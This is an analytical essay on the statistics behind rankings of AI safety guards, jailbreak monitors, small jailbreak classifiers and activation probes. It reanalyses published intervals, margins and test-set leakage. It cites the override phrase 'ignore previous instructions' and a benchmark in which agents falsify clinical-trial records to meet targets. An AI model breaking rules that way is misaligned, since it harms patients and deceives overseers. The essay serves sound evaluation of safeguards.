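A ranking of four detectors implies six claims, one for each pair, and the data may support only some of them. The ranking looks equally certain throughout, because some detector has to be listed second even when the test results don't show which one belongs there.

### Four guards for agents that operate a computer

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) ranks four guards for AI agents that operate a desktop computer. Before the agent acts, the guard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. For example, if the user asks the agent to clear YouTube from the browsing history, also deleting other sites' entries would be unsafe. People labelled the test's 324 actions as allowed (80), unrelated (116) or unsafe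 (128). Three of the guards are general-purpose models given the same instructions: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fourth, DeAction, comes from an earlier project and here also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gemini labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly, GPT 5.1 63.3%, Claude 60.2% and DeAction 58.0%. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan computed a paired bootstrap interval for each pair from 10,000 resamples of the actions. Gemini leads GPT 5.1 by 16.6 points, plus or minus 5.9, and its leads over the other two are larger. With a Bonferroni correction for six pairs, its lead over GPT 5.1 is still at least 8 points, so Gemini "beats" the other three on this benchmark.

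The data do not settle the order of the other three. GPT 5.1 leads Claude by 3.1 points, plus or minus 6.2, and DeAction by 5.3, plus or minus 7.1. Claude leads DeAction by 2.2, plus or minus 5.6. Claude could be as much as 9.3 points worse than GPT 5.1, so it fails a non-inferiority test even with a margin of 5 points. GPT 5.1 is at most 3.1 points worse than Claude, so it passes the same test. A company that would accept a loss of 5 points could therefore replace Claude with GPT 5.1, but the data would not justify replacing GPT 5.1 with Claude.

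Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan write that the Claude guard "performs slightly better overall" than DeAction, but their own interval does not support this. Their claim about unsafe actions is much better supported, since the Claude guard labelled 48% of these as unsafe and DeAction labelled 21%. Even if the two guards never recognized the same unsafe action, the interval on that gap would run from about 13 to 41 points.

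Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for choosing between second and third place. A guard that confuses "unrelated" with "unsafe" loses accuracy but still blocks the action. The published precision and F1 scores imply that GPT 5.1 let through about 56 of the 244 actions it should have blocked, compared with about 39 for Claude. But Claude blocked about 24 of the 80 actions it should have allowed, compared with about 11 for GPT 5.1. A user who worries more about damage than about interruptions might reasonably prefer Claude, the guard in third place.

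### Where Gemini's lead comes from

Gemini 3 Pro Preview also helped write the test, proposing the actions in 217 of the 324 items, although the guards did not see the invented task behind each proposal. We can use the accuracy figures for the different sources of items to work out how much of the lead comes from each source.

| Actions | Number | Gemini correct | GPT 5.1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
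| Proposed by Gemini | 217 | 181 | 129 |
| From real runs of an agent | 107 | 78 | 76 |

Gemini labelled 54 more actions correctly than GPT 5.1, but 52 of the 54 came from actions Gemini itself had proposed. On the other 107 actions, Gemini leads by 1.9 points. The two guards disagree on at least ten of these, so the confidence interval extends at least 5.8 points either side of that lead and includes zero. On the 58 actions from tasks with planted hazards, which are probably the closest to the intended use, GPT 5.1 labelled four more correctly. That doesn't settle the order either, because even if the guards disagreed on only four actions and GPT 5.1 was right on all of them, the exact p-value would be 12.5%.

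Gemini may find its own proposals easier to recognize, as a Mistral model seems to have done in *BELLS-O*. GPT 5.1 may also be bad at spotting unrelated actions. It recognized only 37% of the 116 in the test, 110 of which came from Gemini. Claude, which has no such link to the test, also did much better than GPT 5.1 on the proposals that were not meant to be unsafe (66.1% against 45.5%), so GPT 5.1's weakness probably explains at least part of the gap. Either way, "beats" applies to this mixture of items, and anyone repeating the claim should mention that Gemini, the winner, proposed two thirds of the actions.

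The winning guard, Gemini, made little measurable difference in use. An agent working alone completed 28 of 45 hazardous tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guard, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guard stopped the other two. The abstract reports this two-task difference as a reduction in unsafe completion from 37.8% to 33.3%. The Bonett–Price interval on that reduction runs from about -4 to +12.5 percentage points, so the data do not settle whether this guard is better than no guard.

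### Two jailbreak monitors and a gap with no interval

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared two monitors that check a stream of jailbreak prompts for an unfamiliar attack method. Persist-3 bases each decision on the last 12 prompts, while SR-DKW accumulates evidence over the whole stream. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt to a stricter review, which the researchers assume will stop the attack.

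Each monitor was added to an existing guardrail called MTK and tested on replayed recorded streams. Each of ten attack methods served in turn as the unfamiliar one, with five random seeds per method. MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Persist-3 raised this share by 7.4 percentage points (interval [3.3, 11.8]), and SR-DKW raised it by 10.0 points ([4.1, 16.1]), a gain 2.6 points larger.

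Qian and colleagues did not compute an interval for this gap, and in their appendix they decline to claim that it is significant. In their main text they say that SR-DKW "blocks more attacks", which is true of the replay, where the totals were 915 and 845 out of 1,729. They were right to leave open whether it would also block more attacks by new methods.

The two published intervals have half-widths of about 4.3 and 6.0 points, so the standard errors are about 2.2 and 3.1. By the formula for a paired standard error, the interval on the 2.6-point gap would exclude zero only if the two monitors' gains had a correlation above about 0.93 across attack methods. With a second guardrail, Prompt Guard 2, the gap is again 2.6 points, but the half-widths are 5.0 and 8.0. The paired interval's half-width can't be smaller than the 3.0-point difference between those half-widths, so on this approximation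 the interval includes zero whatever the correlation.

The missing calculation is a paired bootstrap on the difference between the two monitors' gains in each of the 50 set-ups. Each resample should draw ten attack methods, not single prompts, and keep each method's five seeds together. Qian and colleagues already had the 50 differences, since they averaged them to get 0.026. They also used the same resampling for each monitor's gain over the guardrail.

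The result would still depend on only ten attack methods. A bootstrap over ten units tends to give an interval nearly a fifth too narrow. In a simple sign test, SR-DKW would have to do better on at least nine of the ten methods to be significantly ahead. More prompts from the same ten methods would hardly help, because the question is about unseen methods. If the two gains had a correlation of 0.8, the comparison would need about 40 methods to have an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 2.6 points.

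Even a clear interval would not show that SR-DKW is the better monitor. SR-DKW sent an extra 10.9% of the prompts in these streams to review, compared with 8.0% for Persist-3, and the two monitors stopped almost the same number of attacks per 100 extra reviews (7.66 for SR-DKW and 7.28 for Persist-3). Qian and colleagues did not set the monitors to equal alarm rates in this experiment, so a lower threshold for Persist-3 might close the gap.

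The intervals also make the gains over MTK alone look more impressive than they are. The combined system blocks a prompt if either part would, so adding a monitor can never reduce the number of blocked attacks, and even a monitor that raised alarms at random would show a gain. A buyer can use the intervals to judge how large the gains are, but intervals above zero are only weak evidence that the monitors are good.

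In a separate experiment with matched limits on false alarms, SR-DKW detected 64.8% of unfamiliar methods [49.0, 79.3] and Persist-3 detected 45.8% [33.5, 62.7]. These intervals also overlap, but the gap is 19 points, so a correlation of about 0.2 between the two estimates would be enough for the interval on their difference to exclude zero. The actual correlation is probably higher, because both monitors start from the same scores and a method that resembles known attacks should be hard for either to detect. SR-DKW is therefore probably ahead in this experiment, although here too nobody has published the paired interval.

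### A gap that only the paired interval separates

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) did compute the paired interval in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, and it changed the conclusion. They compared 12 AI models, not detectors, by how often each broke an ethical, legal or safety rule to reach a performance target. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30 who are eligible, and it can falsify other patients' records to reach 50.

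Grok-4.20 broke the rules in 62.8% of its runs, with an interval of [48.7, 76.2], and Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8% [30.0, 57.5]. The paired interval on the 19.1-point gap is [5.2, 32.9], which shows that Grok-4.20 is worse, although the separate intervals overlap by almost 9 points and would not settle the order on their own. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results across scenarios. Without this correlation, the interval on the gap would have been about [-0.3, 38.5], which includes zero.

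Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Qwen3.6-27B both had a violation rate of 43.8%. The interval for the difference is [-16.2, +16.2] points, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the models differ. Claiming that they match would have required a margin of more than 16 points. Even with identical scores, the data are compatible with either model being much safer.

Li and colleagues chose their six contrasts after seeing the results and did not correct for all 66 possible pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for 66 pairs, the interval for the difference between Grok-4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B would widen to about [-5, +43], and their order would be unresolved again. A ranked table of all 12 models needs the corrected intervals, as with the ten pairs in *BELLS-O*.

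### How a table should show unresolved ranks

A table can give each system a range of ranks instead of a single one. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) sets out a rule for this that needs only the corrected paired tests. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals that are significantly better in those tests. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number of rivals that are significantly worse. *OSGuard*'s results would then look like this.

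| Guard | Accuracy on 324 actions | Possible ranks | Order unresolved against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 1 | none |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 2–4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 2–4 | GPT 5.1, DeAction |
| DeAction | 58.0% | 2–4 | GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The last column is needed because rank ranges can overlap even when a test separates two systems. If a test shows that A is better than C, but no test separates B from either, the ranges are 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C. The ranges for A and C both include second place, even though A is better than C.

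Ranges of possible ranks are often wide in the middle of a long list. *csranks* (2024), a guide to a software package for calculating them, reports that the United Kingdom's true rank in an international mathematics test could be anywhere from 7 to 23. For a buyer who wants a shortlist, *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) proposes sorting systems into those certainly in the top few, those certainly outside the top few, and those unresolved. For a company with time to try two of the guards in *OSGuard*, Gemini is certainly in the top two, but the data do not rule out any of the others for second place.

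The ranges of possible ranks are reliable only if the intervals behind them are. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The tests separated the models clearly when they treated every answer as independent. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the ranges widened, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Rankings of jailbreak monitors need intervals computed in this second way, with attack methods as the sample.

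A shared range of ranks does not show that systems are equally good. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) assigns the ranks 1–2 to both of two institutions that are exactly tied for first, but a small test can produce the same range for two that are far apart. Even Neuhof and Benjamini call their models "almost equivalent" on virology because the tests found no significant differences, though that result does not establish near-equivalence. The table for *OSGuard* should therefore carry a note such as "The order of the last three guards could not be determined from 324 actions, and gaps of up to 12 points between them remain possible."

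## A small classifier that beats guard models, and how far the claim reaches

A statistically secure comparison can still mislead readers who apply it to data unlike the test set. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares small jailbreak classifiers with published guard models. On the paper's main test set, a classifier with 129 million parameters is 31 percentage points more accurate than a guard model with 7 billion. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, but it remains unclear which other prompts the result applies to.

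### The classifiers, the datasets and the costs

Five of the small classifiers run on ordinary processors, without the GPUs (specialized processors) that most guard models need. They count the words and short strings of characters in a prompt, weight the counts, and pass them to a standard statistical method such as a support vector machine (SVM) or LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The sixth, Mamba-130M, is a small language model that reads a prompt in order and keeps a compressed summary of what it has read. Despite the paper's title, Mamba needs a GPU, since it takes 1.7 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor and 0.024 seconds on a GPU.

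Majhi and colleagues also trained two larger language models, DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2B, on the same jailbreak data. They tested six guard models as their developers published them, including Meta's PromptGuard, Google's ShieldGemma-2B and the Allen Institute's WildGuard-7B.

The prompts came from nine public collections, which Majhi and colleagues arranged into three datasets.

- D1 mixes all nine sources and splits them at random, with 27,641 prompts for training and 5,924 for testing (3,168 harmful and 2,756 harmless).
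- D2 uses four sources for training and the other five for testing. Its test set has 3,196 harmful prompts and only 100 harmless ones.
- D3 is D1 with disguised text, such as "4" for "a", misspellings and invisible characters.

For three of the guard models, the paper gives the number of D1 prompts that only one of the two detectors classified correctly.

| Guard model | Only Mamba right | Only the guard right | Mamba's lead in accuracy, 95% interval | Guard's cost per million prompts |
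|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 1,962 | 130 | 30.9 points [29.6, 32.2] | $140.78 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 2,181 | 100 | 35.1 points [33.8, 36.4] | $16.84 |
| PromptGuard | 2,533 | 127 | 40.6 points [39.3, 42.0] | $4.03 |

Mamba costs $6.80 per million prompts, about a twentieth of WildGuard's cost but more than PromptGuard's. These estimates assume that a rented cloud machine handles one prompt at a time.

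### Why "beats" is justified on D1

The WildGuard interval comes from the formula for discordant items. The gap is (1,962 - 130) / 5,924, or 30.9 points. The standard error is √(2,092 - 1,832²/5,924) / 5,924, or 0.66 points, so the interval extends 1.3 points on either side of the gap.

That interval treats the prompts as independent, which is doubtful because many jailbreaks share a template. In *BELLS-O*, heavy repetition in one jailbreak dataset multiplied the variance by about 53. If repetition in D1 had the same effect, the interval would still be entirely above zero, running from about 21 to 40 points.

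Mamba also strictly dominates WildGuard, because it caught more of the harmful prompts and flagged fewer of the harmless ones. WildGuard's published precision and recall imply that it caught 80% of the harmful prompts and flagged about 53% of the harmless ones. Mamba caught 96% and flagged about 4%. Nearly three quarters of Mamba's lead in accuracy comes from WildGuard's false alarms.

### Two large differences that cancel out

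On D2, only Mamba is right on 59 prompts and only PromptGuard on 81. McNemar's test gives p = 0.076, and Majhi and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable. Mamba's accuracy minus PromptGuard's is -0.7 points, with an interval of [-1.4, +0.04], so neither detector can be said to beat the other on accuracy. The interval fits inside a 2-point margin, so "matches within 2 points" would be correct for accuracy on D2 if that margin had been set beforehand.

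It would also badly mislead a buyer. PromptGuard flagged all 100 harmless prompts, while Mamba cleared 58 of them. This is enough to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

| D2 prompts | Only Mamba right | Only PromptGuard right | Gap in points, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,196 harmful | 1 | 81 | -2.5 [-3.1, -2.0] |
| 100 harmless | 58 | 0 | +58 [+48, +68] |
| All 3,296 | 59 | 81 | -0.7 [-1.4, +0.04] |

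Mamba has a worse detection rate and a far better false positive rate, and both differences are clear. They nearly cancel in overall accuracy because 97% of the prompts are harmful. If less than about 96% were harmful, Mamba would have the higher accuracy, and on D1's mixture it would lead by about 26 points. Majhi and colleagues warn that the two models are not interchangeable.

Neither detector would be usable at these settings. PromptGuard would block every message on the airline's website. Mamba would block about 42% of the harmless ones, although that figure is uncertain by about 10 points and comes from a single source.

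### What the classifier had seen before

Mamba's training prompts came from the same nine collections as D1's test prompts. The guard models were trained on other data, so Majhi and colleagues say these models are not their primary comparison. They checked that no identical text appeared in both the training and test sets, but that check would not catch the same jailbreak template with a different question inside it.

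Mamba's advantage on D1 disappears in the fairer comparison, with models trained on the same data. Gemma-2B is right on 97.3% of prompts, LightGBM on 96.6%, a simple SVM on 96.2% and Mamba on 95.8%. Even if Gemma and Mamba never made a mistake on the same prompt, Gemma's lead of 1.5 points would have an interval of about 0.8 to 2.2, so Gemma beats Mamba. An SVM that costs $0.17 per million prompts would also have beaten WildGuard by about 31 points. Mamba's large lead over WildGuard on D1 therefore seems to come mainly from the training data, not from anything special about Mamba.

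D2 was meant to test detectors on unfamiliar sources, but Mamba had probably seen those sources in training. The paper reports results on all three datasets for a single trained version of Mamba, and D1's training set covers all nine sources, including the five that D2 holds out. Training on D1 instead of the four permitted sources raised Gemma's F1 score on D2 from 0.795 to 0.997 and DeBERTa's from 0.645 to 0.969. Since D1's training set is a random 70% of the whole collection, it would contain most of D2's test prompts unless Majhi and colleagues removed them. Mamba's score of 0.981 is much closer to the scores of the models trained on D1. It is also slightly below the 0.985 that a detector would get by flagging every prompt.

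The same doubt applies to the abstract's claim that the small classifiers outperform the larger models by 26 points on the disguised prompts of D3. LightGBM scores 0.948 on D3 in the main results but only 0.35 in an appendix, apparently after training on undisguised prompts. If the 0.948 comes from training on disguised prompts and Gemma never saw any, the 26-point gap is weak evidence about which type of model handles disguised prompts better.

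Differences in what counts as harmful also put the guard models at a disadvantage. Llama-Guard-3-1B has an F1 score of zero on D1, and Majhi and colleagues explain that its safety categories do not cover instructions such as "ignore previous instructions". That explanation is reasonable for D1, but the model also scored zero on D2, which contains hundreds of direct requests for harmful help. A fault in the set-up seems more likely there.

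It is therefore correct to say that Mamba beats WildGuard on D1, but the broader claim that small classifiers beat guard models is not yet supported. The narrower claim can still be useful. If the airline had thousands of labelled messages from its own website, training a small classifier on them might well work better than buying a guard model. The airline could test this by training the classifier on messages from earlier months and comparing it with the guard model on messages from later months.

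### A test that would widen the claim

The usual way to test a detector on new sources is to leave out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for activation probes, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with an ordinary random split, but 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, the AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

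This happens because datasets have recognizable styles. Six of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe that has learned to recognize company emails, for example, can label a whole dataset of them correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop, however, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

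Some detectors lose much more performance than others on unfamiliar benchmarks, which can change how they compare. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compares several probes on seven safety benchmarks. On familiar benchmarks, a simple method based on class averages had an AUROC 0.043 lower than the best trained probes. On benchmarks left out of training, it had the same pooled AUROC as one of those probes, 0.889. It also outperformed the best single-layer probe, which had beaten it on every model when the benchmarks were familiar.

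Published guard models can also do better on familiar data than on new data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, with a significant lead over each of the others. But its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The new prompts were also different in kind, and many presented a harmful request as business or research, so difficulty may explain part of the drop. Young proposes judging guard models mainly by how well they generalize. A small drop is not enough, because a detector that flags prompts at random would have no drop. A buyer needs to know the gap between two detectors on the same new prompts.

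A detector can also fail on new data because the new data tests a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, and a score of zero on 200 unseen prompts. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization, but the failure may have little to do with the prompts being new, because the detector is designed to detect hidden instructions and the unseen prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful.

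To widen the claim about Mamba, an evaluator could retrain it nine times, leaving out one source each time, and compare it with WildGuard on the source left out. The sample would then be the nine differences in score rather than thousands of prompts. If those differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval on their average would extend about 15 points to either side, so it would exclude zero for an average lead of 31 points but not for one of 10. The evaluator would also need harmless prompts from new sources, because four of the five sources in D2's test set supply none, and without them a detector could win by flagging everything, as PromptGuard nearly did.

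### A precise answer to the wrong question

Testing on new data does not help if the test compares the wrong things. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, studied nine detectors of machine-written text. Researchers usually test the robustness of such detectors by altering the machine-written text, for example by paraphrasing it or inserting invisible characters, and comparing it with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi applied 11 alterations to texts from RAID, a large public collection, which gave 99 combinations of detector and alteration.

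In 22 of the 99 combinations, the alteration seemed to raise the detector's AUROC, significantly in 18 of them. It would be odd if attacks made detectors better. When Shill and Nandi altered the human text in the same way, no significant gain remained, and 39 combinations were significantly worse than with unaltered text. A few AUROCs were still slightly higher, so "no gain was shown" is more accurate than "no gain remained". On a second collection, 13 significant gains out of 63 combinations also disappeared.

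One of the detectors scores a text by how predictable its words are to a language model. On unaltered text, its AUROC was 0.752. When only the machine-written texts contained invisible characters, the AUROC rose to 0.996, because the detector could separate texts with the characters from texts without them. When the human texts contained them too, it fell to 0.576. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 98% of human texts with the characters.

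The original intervals, which came from a bootstrap that repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times, correctly showed that the detector could separate altered machine text from unaltered human text. But this was not the right comparison, because honest writers also alter their text when they correct their grammar, reformat documents or paste from other programs. Few honest writers would submit text with as many invisible characters as these samples, so the 98% rate does not predict how often they would be falsely accused. Removing the characters before scoring brought the rate back to 1%.

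The disguised prompts in D3 pass this check, because Majhi and colleagues altered the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones.

### What a lead of 1.49 points supports

A much smaller gap can support a more useful claim if the test is new to the winning detector. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudiAct, a guard model for requests that may include images. It can allow a request, allow it with a warning, ask for more information, or refuse. The researchers placed JudiAct and seven other guards in front of the same assistant and scored the answers users would receive on nine public benchmarks. They found no exact copies of the benchmarks' text in JudiAct's training data.

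JudiAct averaged 78.9% across the nine benchmarks, and the best of the other guards, GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B, averaged 77.4%. The gap is 1.49 points, with an interval of [0.66, 2.38] from a bootstrap that kept related items together. The p-value is 0.0008 after correction for multiple tests. "Beats" is therefore correct for the average score on these benchmarks, although the advantage may be well under a point.

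He and colleagues also tested the guards after the assistant had written its answer. In that setting, JudiAct led the strongest alternative by 0.81 points [0.14, 1.60], but the corrected p-value was 0.053. The interval and the p-value disagree because they come from different methods, a bootstrap and a permutation test (which swaps the two guards' results at random to see how large a gap chance alone would produce). The correction probably didn't cause the disagreement, since the method they used leaves the largest p-value in a group unchanged. With a result this close to the significance threshold, it is safe to say only that JudiAct "is not worse", but the abstract says that it outperforms the other guards in both settings.

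The results behind the average are also mixed. When the detectors judge requests before the assistant answers, JudiAct scores higher than GuardReasoner on five benchmarks and lower on four. It leads by 9.4 points on MM-SafetyBench, which tests harmful requests with images, and trails by 4.3 on XSTest, which tests whether a guard can refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones that sound similar. Without MM-SafetyBench, the average lead would shrink to about 0.4 points. A buyer whose users rarely send images might reasonably prefer GuardReasoner.

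The bootstrap drew new items from the same nine benchmarks, so its interval does not account for variation in the choice of benchmarks. If we treat the nine gaps as the sample instead, the interval for their average runs from about -1.9 to +4.8 points. It remains unclear whether JudiAct would also lead on a tenth benchmark. He and colleagues trained JudiAct only once, so the result also applies only to this version, not to their training method in general.

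JudiAct's results on its own benchmark resemble Mamba's on D1. JudiAct leads three other models by 26 to 41 points in choosing among the four actions, after training on more than 20,000 examples that He and colleagues built the same way as the benchmark. Most of the other guards learned only to answer "safe" or "unsafe". When the four actions are reduced to proceeding or withholding help, JudiAct's lead over the best of the other guards falls to about 7 or 8 points. On three public tests of that simpler decision, two other guards have higher average scores than JudiAct.

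## Activation probes said to match costlier detectors

The small classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested process every message from scratch. An activation probe avoids most of that work by reusing numbers that the chat assistant computes anyway. When a probe adds almost no computation, its developers need to show only that it is not much worse than a guard model. They usually call it "comparable" or "on par", which is a claim of non-inferiority or equivalence and needs a margin.

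### How a probe is trained, and what it saves

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it updates at every layer. To train a probe, researchers run messages labelled harmful or harmless through the model and save the lists from one layer. The simplest probe averages the lists over all the tokens, multiplies each number in the average by its own weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these weights, but not the language model, until harmful messages score high and harmless ones score low. An attention probe has a second set of weights, which determines how much each token counts.

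McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each token is represented by 8,192 numbers at the layer they chose, so an attention probe has 16,384 weights and needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. They estimate that a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations per token, about a million times as many. Their claim of "six orders-of-magnitude" therefore holds if the probe can reuse activations the assistant has already computed. Only a company that runs the assistant itself can do this. An airline that rents an assistant from a vendor usually can't access its activations.

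The ratio is also of little use in deciding how much loss to accept. If the airline's guard model costs $300 a month, a probe saves at most $300 a month, whether it is a thousand or a million times cheaper. At $200 per missed message, that covers 1.5 extra misses a month. With 1,000 harmful messages a month, the margin on the detection rate could be no wider than 0.15 percentage points.

### "Comparable" on high-stakes conversations

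McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, whose text suggests that serious harm could follow, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on 8,000 synthetic messages that GPT-4o wrote in four languages, and tested them on 6,461 texts from six other datasets, including medical notes and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, half of them as high-stakes. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted all of these models to judge the texts, and also fine-tuned those with up to 12 billion parameters on the synthetic messages.

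McKenzie and colleagues call the probes' performance "comparable to that of prompted or finetuned medium-sized LLM monitors" in the abstract, and use "on par" and "rival" elsewhere. They give no margin or paired interval to support these words. The error bars show how much the results varied over three training runs. For prompted models, they write that "error bars do not make sense" because the method is deterministic. But the choice of test texts adds uncertainty even for a deterministic detector, as it does for the repeated runs in *BELLS-O*.

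The data might have supported a claim of non-inferiority to a much larger model. The attention probe's average AUROC over the six datasets was 0.916, and that of the prompted Llama-3.3-70B was 0.929. Given the test set sizes, the interval around this 0.013 gap should extend no more than about 0.03 to either side, even without a paired analysis, so the probe would be non-inferior with a margin of 0.05. However, another table in the paper gives the same prompted model an average of 0.970, apparently on the same test sets. That puts the probe 0.054 behind, which is more than the margin and so rules out a claim of non-inferiority. The two sets of figures also differ on the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, which is 0.039 behind the probe in one and level with it in the other.

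At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes texts and the best language model detected 55%. If the six datasets count equally, the interval on that 12-point gap would extend at most about 6 points either way, even if the two detectors never caught the same text. This calculation treats the thresholds as fixed, although the smallest dataset has only 43 low-stakes texts, which makes its threshold very uncertain. The probe is still probably much worse at this false positive rate. The ranking of two detectors also depends on the measure, since the probe has a higher AUROC than the prompted Llama-3.1-8B but detects fewer high-stakes texts at a 1% false positive rate.

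McKenzie and colleagues say that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives affect users. They suggest using a probe as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, followed by a check that uses more compute. They also report that probes given some extra training on texts from the test sources outperform the best prompted model. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra training, so that result cannot show which type of detector is better.

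The wording can also vary within a single paper in ways that change the claim. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They write that their best probes achieve "comparable performance" to prompted versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, but in the caption of their first figure, they claim "better performance than language models at over 10,000× lower cost".

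### A lead of 0.033 on 135 question families

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, report a paired interval, but it does not support the verb they chose. They studied a model's reliability, not harmful messages. They wrote physics problems in families of four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. A family counts as sensitive if changing the detail cuts the model's probability for the correct answer by about 40% or more. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 70 of the 135 families in the comparison were sensitive.

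The probe uses the model's activations, before the model answers, to predict whether a family is sensitive. Mishra and colleagues trained it on 134 families, scored the one left out, and repeated this for every family. The probe's AUROC was 0.760. The strongest baseline without access to activations used token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A classifier trained on the same labels, with this entropy as its input, had an AUROC of 0.727.

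A paired bootstrap over families put the probe's AUROC 0.033 above the entropy baseline's, with an interval of [-0.074, +0.141]. Mishra and colleagues call the two "statistically indistinguishable", which is fair, but they also say that the probe "matches" the baseline. With the AUROC margin of 0.05 that Tempest-Walters planned to use, the probe fails the non-inferiority test because it could be 0.074 worse. Equivalence would require a margin of more than 0.141. A margin that wide would be hard to defend when the entropy baseline beats chance by only 0.227, so the comparison is unresolved.

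The sample is much too small to support a claim of equivalence within a narrow margin. With 135 families, the interval's half-width is 0.1075, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of families. A half-width of 0.02 would need (0.1075 / 0.02)² × 135, or about 3,900 families, though other claims need fewer.

| What the test should achieve | Assumed true gap | Families needed |
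|---|---|---|
| Interval of ±0.02 | Any | 3,900 |
| 80% chance of showing superiority | +0.033 | 2,900 |
| 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at 0.05 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at 0.05 | +0.033 | 460 |

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their sample cannot resolve gaps of 0.03 to 0.05. They also chose the probe's layer because it performed best of 28 on these same families. The interval does not account for that choice, so the probe's true lead is probably smaller.

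They add that the probe ranked higher in 72% of the bootstrap resamples. This share gives the same information as the interval, so it is not additional evidence that the probe is better. The gap is 0.6 standard errors above zero, so if the resampled gaps are roughly normally distributed, about 73% of them should favour the probe. If the two predictors were equally good, the share would be roughly equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and it would be 72% or higher in about 28% of studies. A 95% interval excludes zero only when the share reaches 97.5%, so 72% does not justify "beats". Kramár and colleagues use a looser standard when they say that a probe found by an automated search outperforms their other baselines, citing a bootstrap probability above 0.95.

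The order also reverses at a fixed threshold. When each predictor flags 10% of the stable families, the probe misses 71.4% of the sensitive ones (catching 20) and the entropy baseline misses 64.3% (catching 25). Even if the baseline caught the same 20 families plus five more, the exact p-value would be 6%, so this comparison is also unresolved.

### Why the baseline should be trained too

Mishra and colleagues argue that papers should by default compare a probe with a fitted baseline, meaning one trained on the same labels. Their own figures support this. The probe leads a classifier based on the words of the prompt by 0.11 and a language model judge given no labelled examples by 0.28, but its lead over the fitted entropy baseline is 0.03 and might be zero. Many papers report only comparisons like the first two, which would lead a reader to conclude that the activations contain a lot of information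 that is unavailable elsewhere. Part of the probe's lead over the judge may come from training on labels rather than from access to activations.

The entropy baseline also takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes its next-token probabilities, and it does not need access to the hidden layers. Non-inferiority can justify replacing a guard model with a probe, because the probe saves money, but it gives no reason to choose the probe over a simpler signal that needs equally little computation. For that, the probe would have to be superior on some measure that matters. Mishra and colleagues suggest calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies, but the evidence is mixed. The probe has a slightly lower squared error (0.204 against 0.214), while the entropy baseline has the lower calibration error (0.091 against 0.104).

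Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built this standard into their study of detectors that check text against written rules. Their main statistic is the probe's lead over the strongest simple baseline, with a paired bootstrap interval. They also set in advance a criterion for beating such baselines, which their probe did not meet. On 11 datasets, each held out of training in turn, the probe and a word-count model both averaged an AUROC of 0.728.

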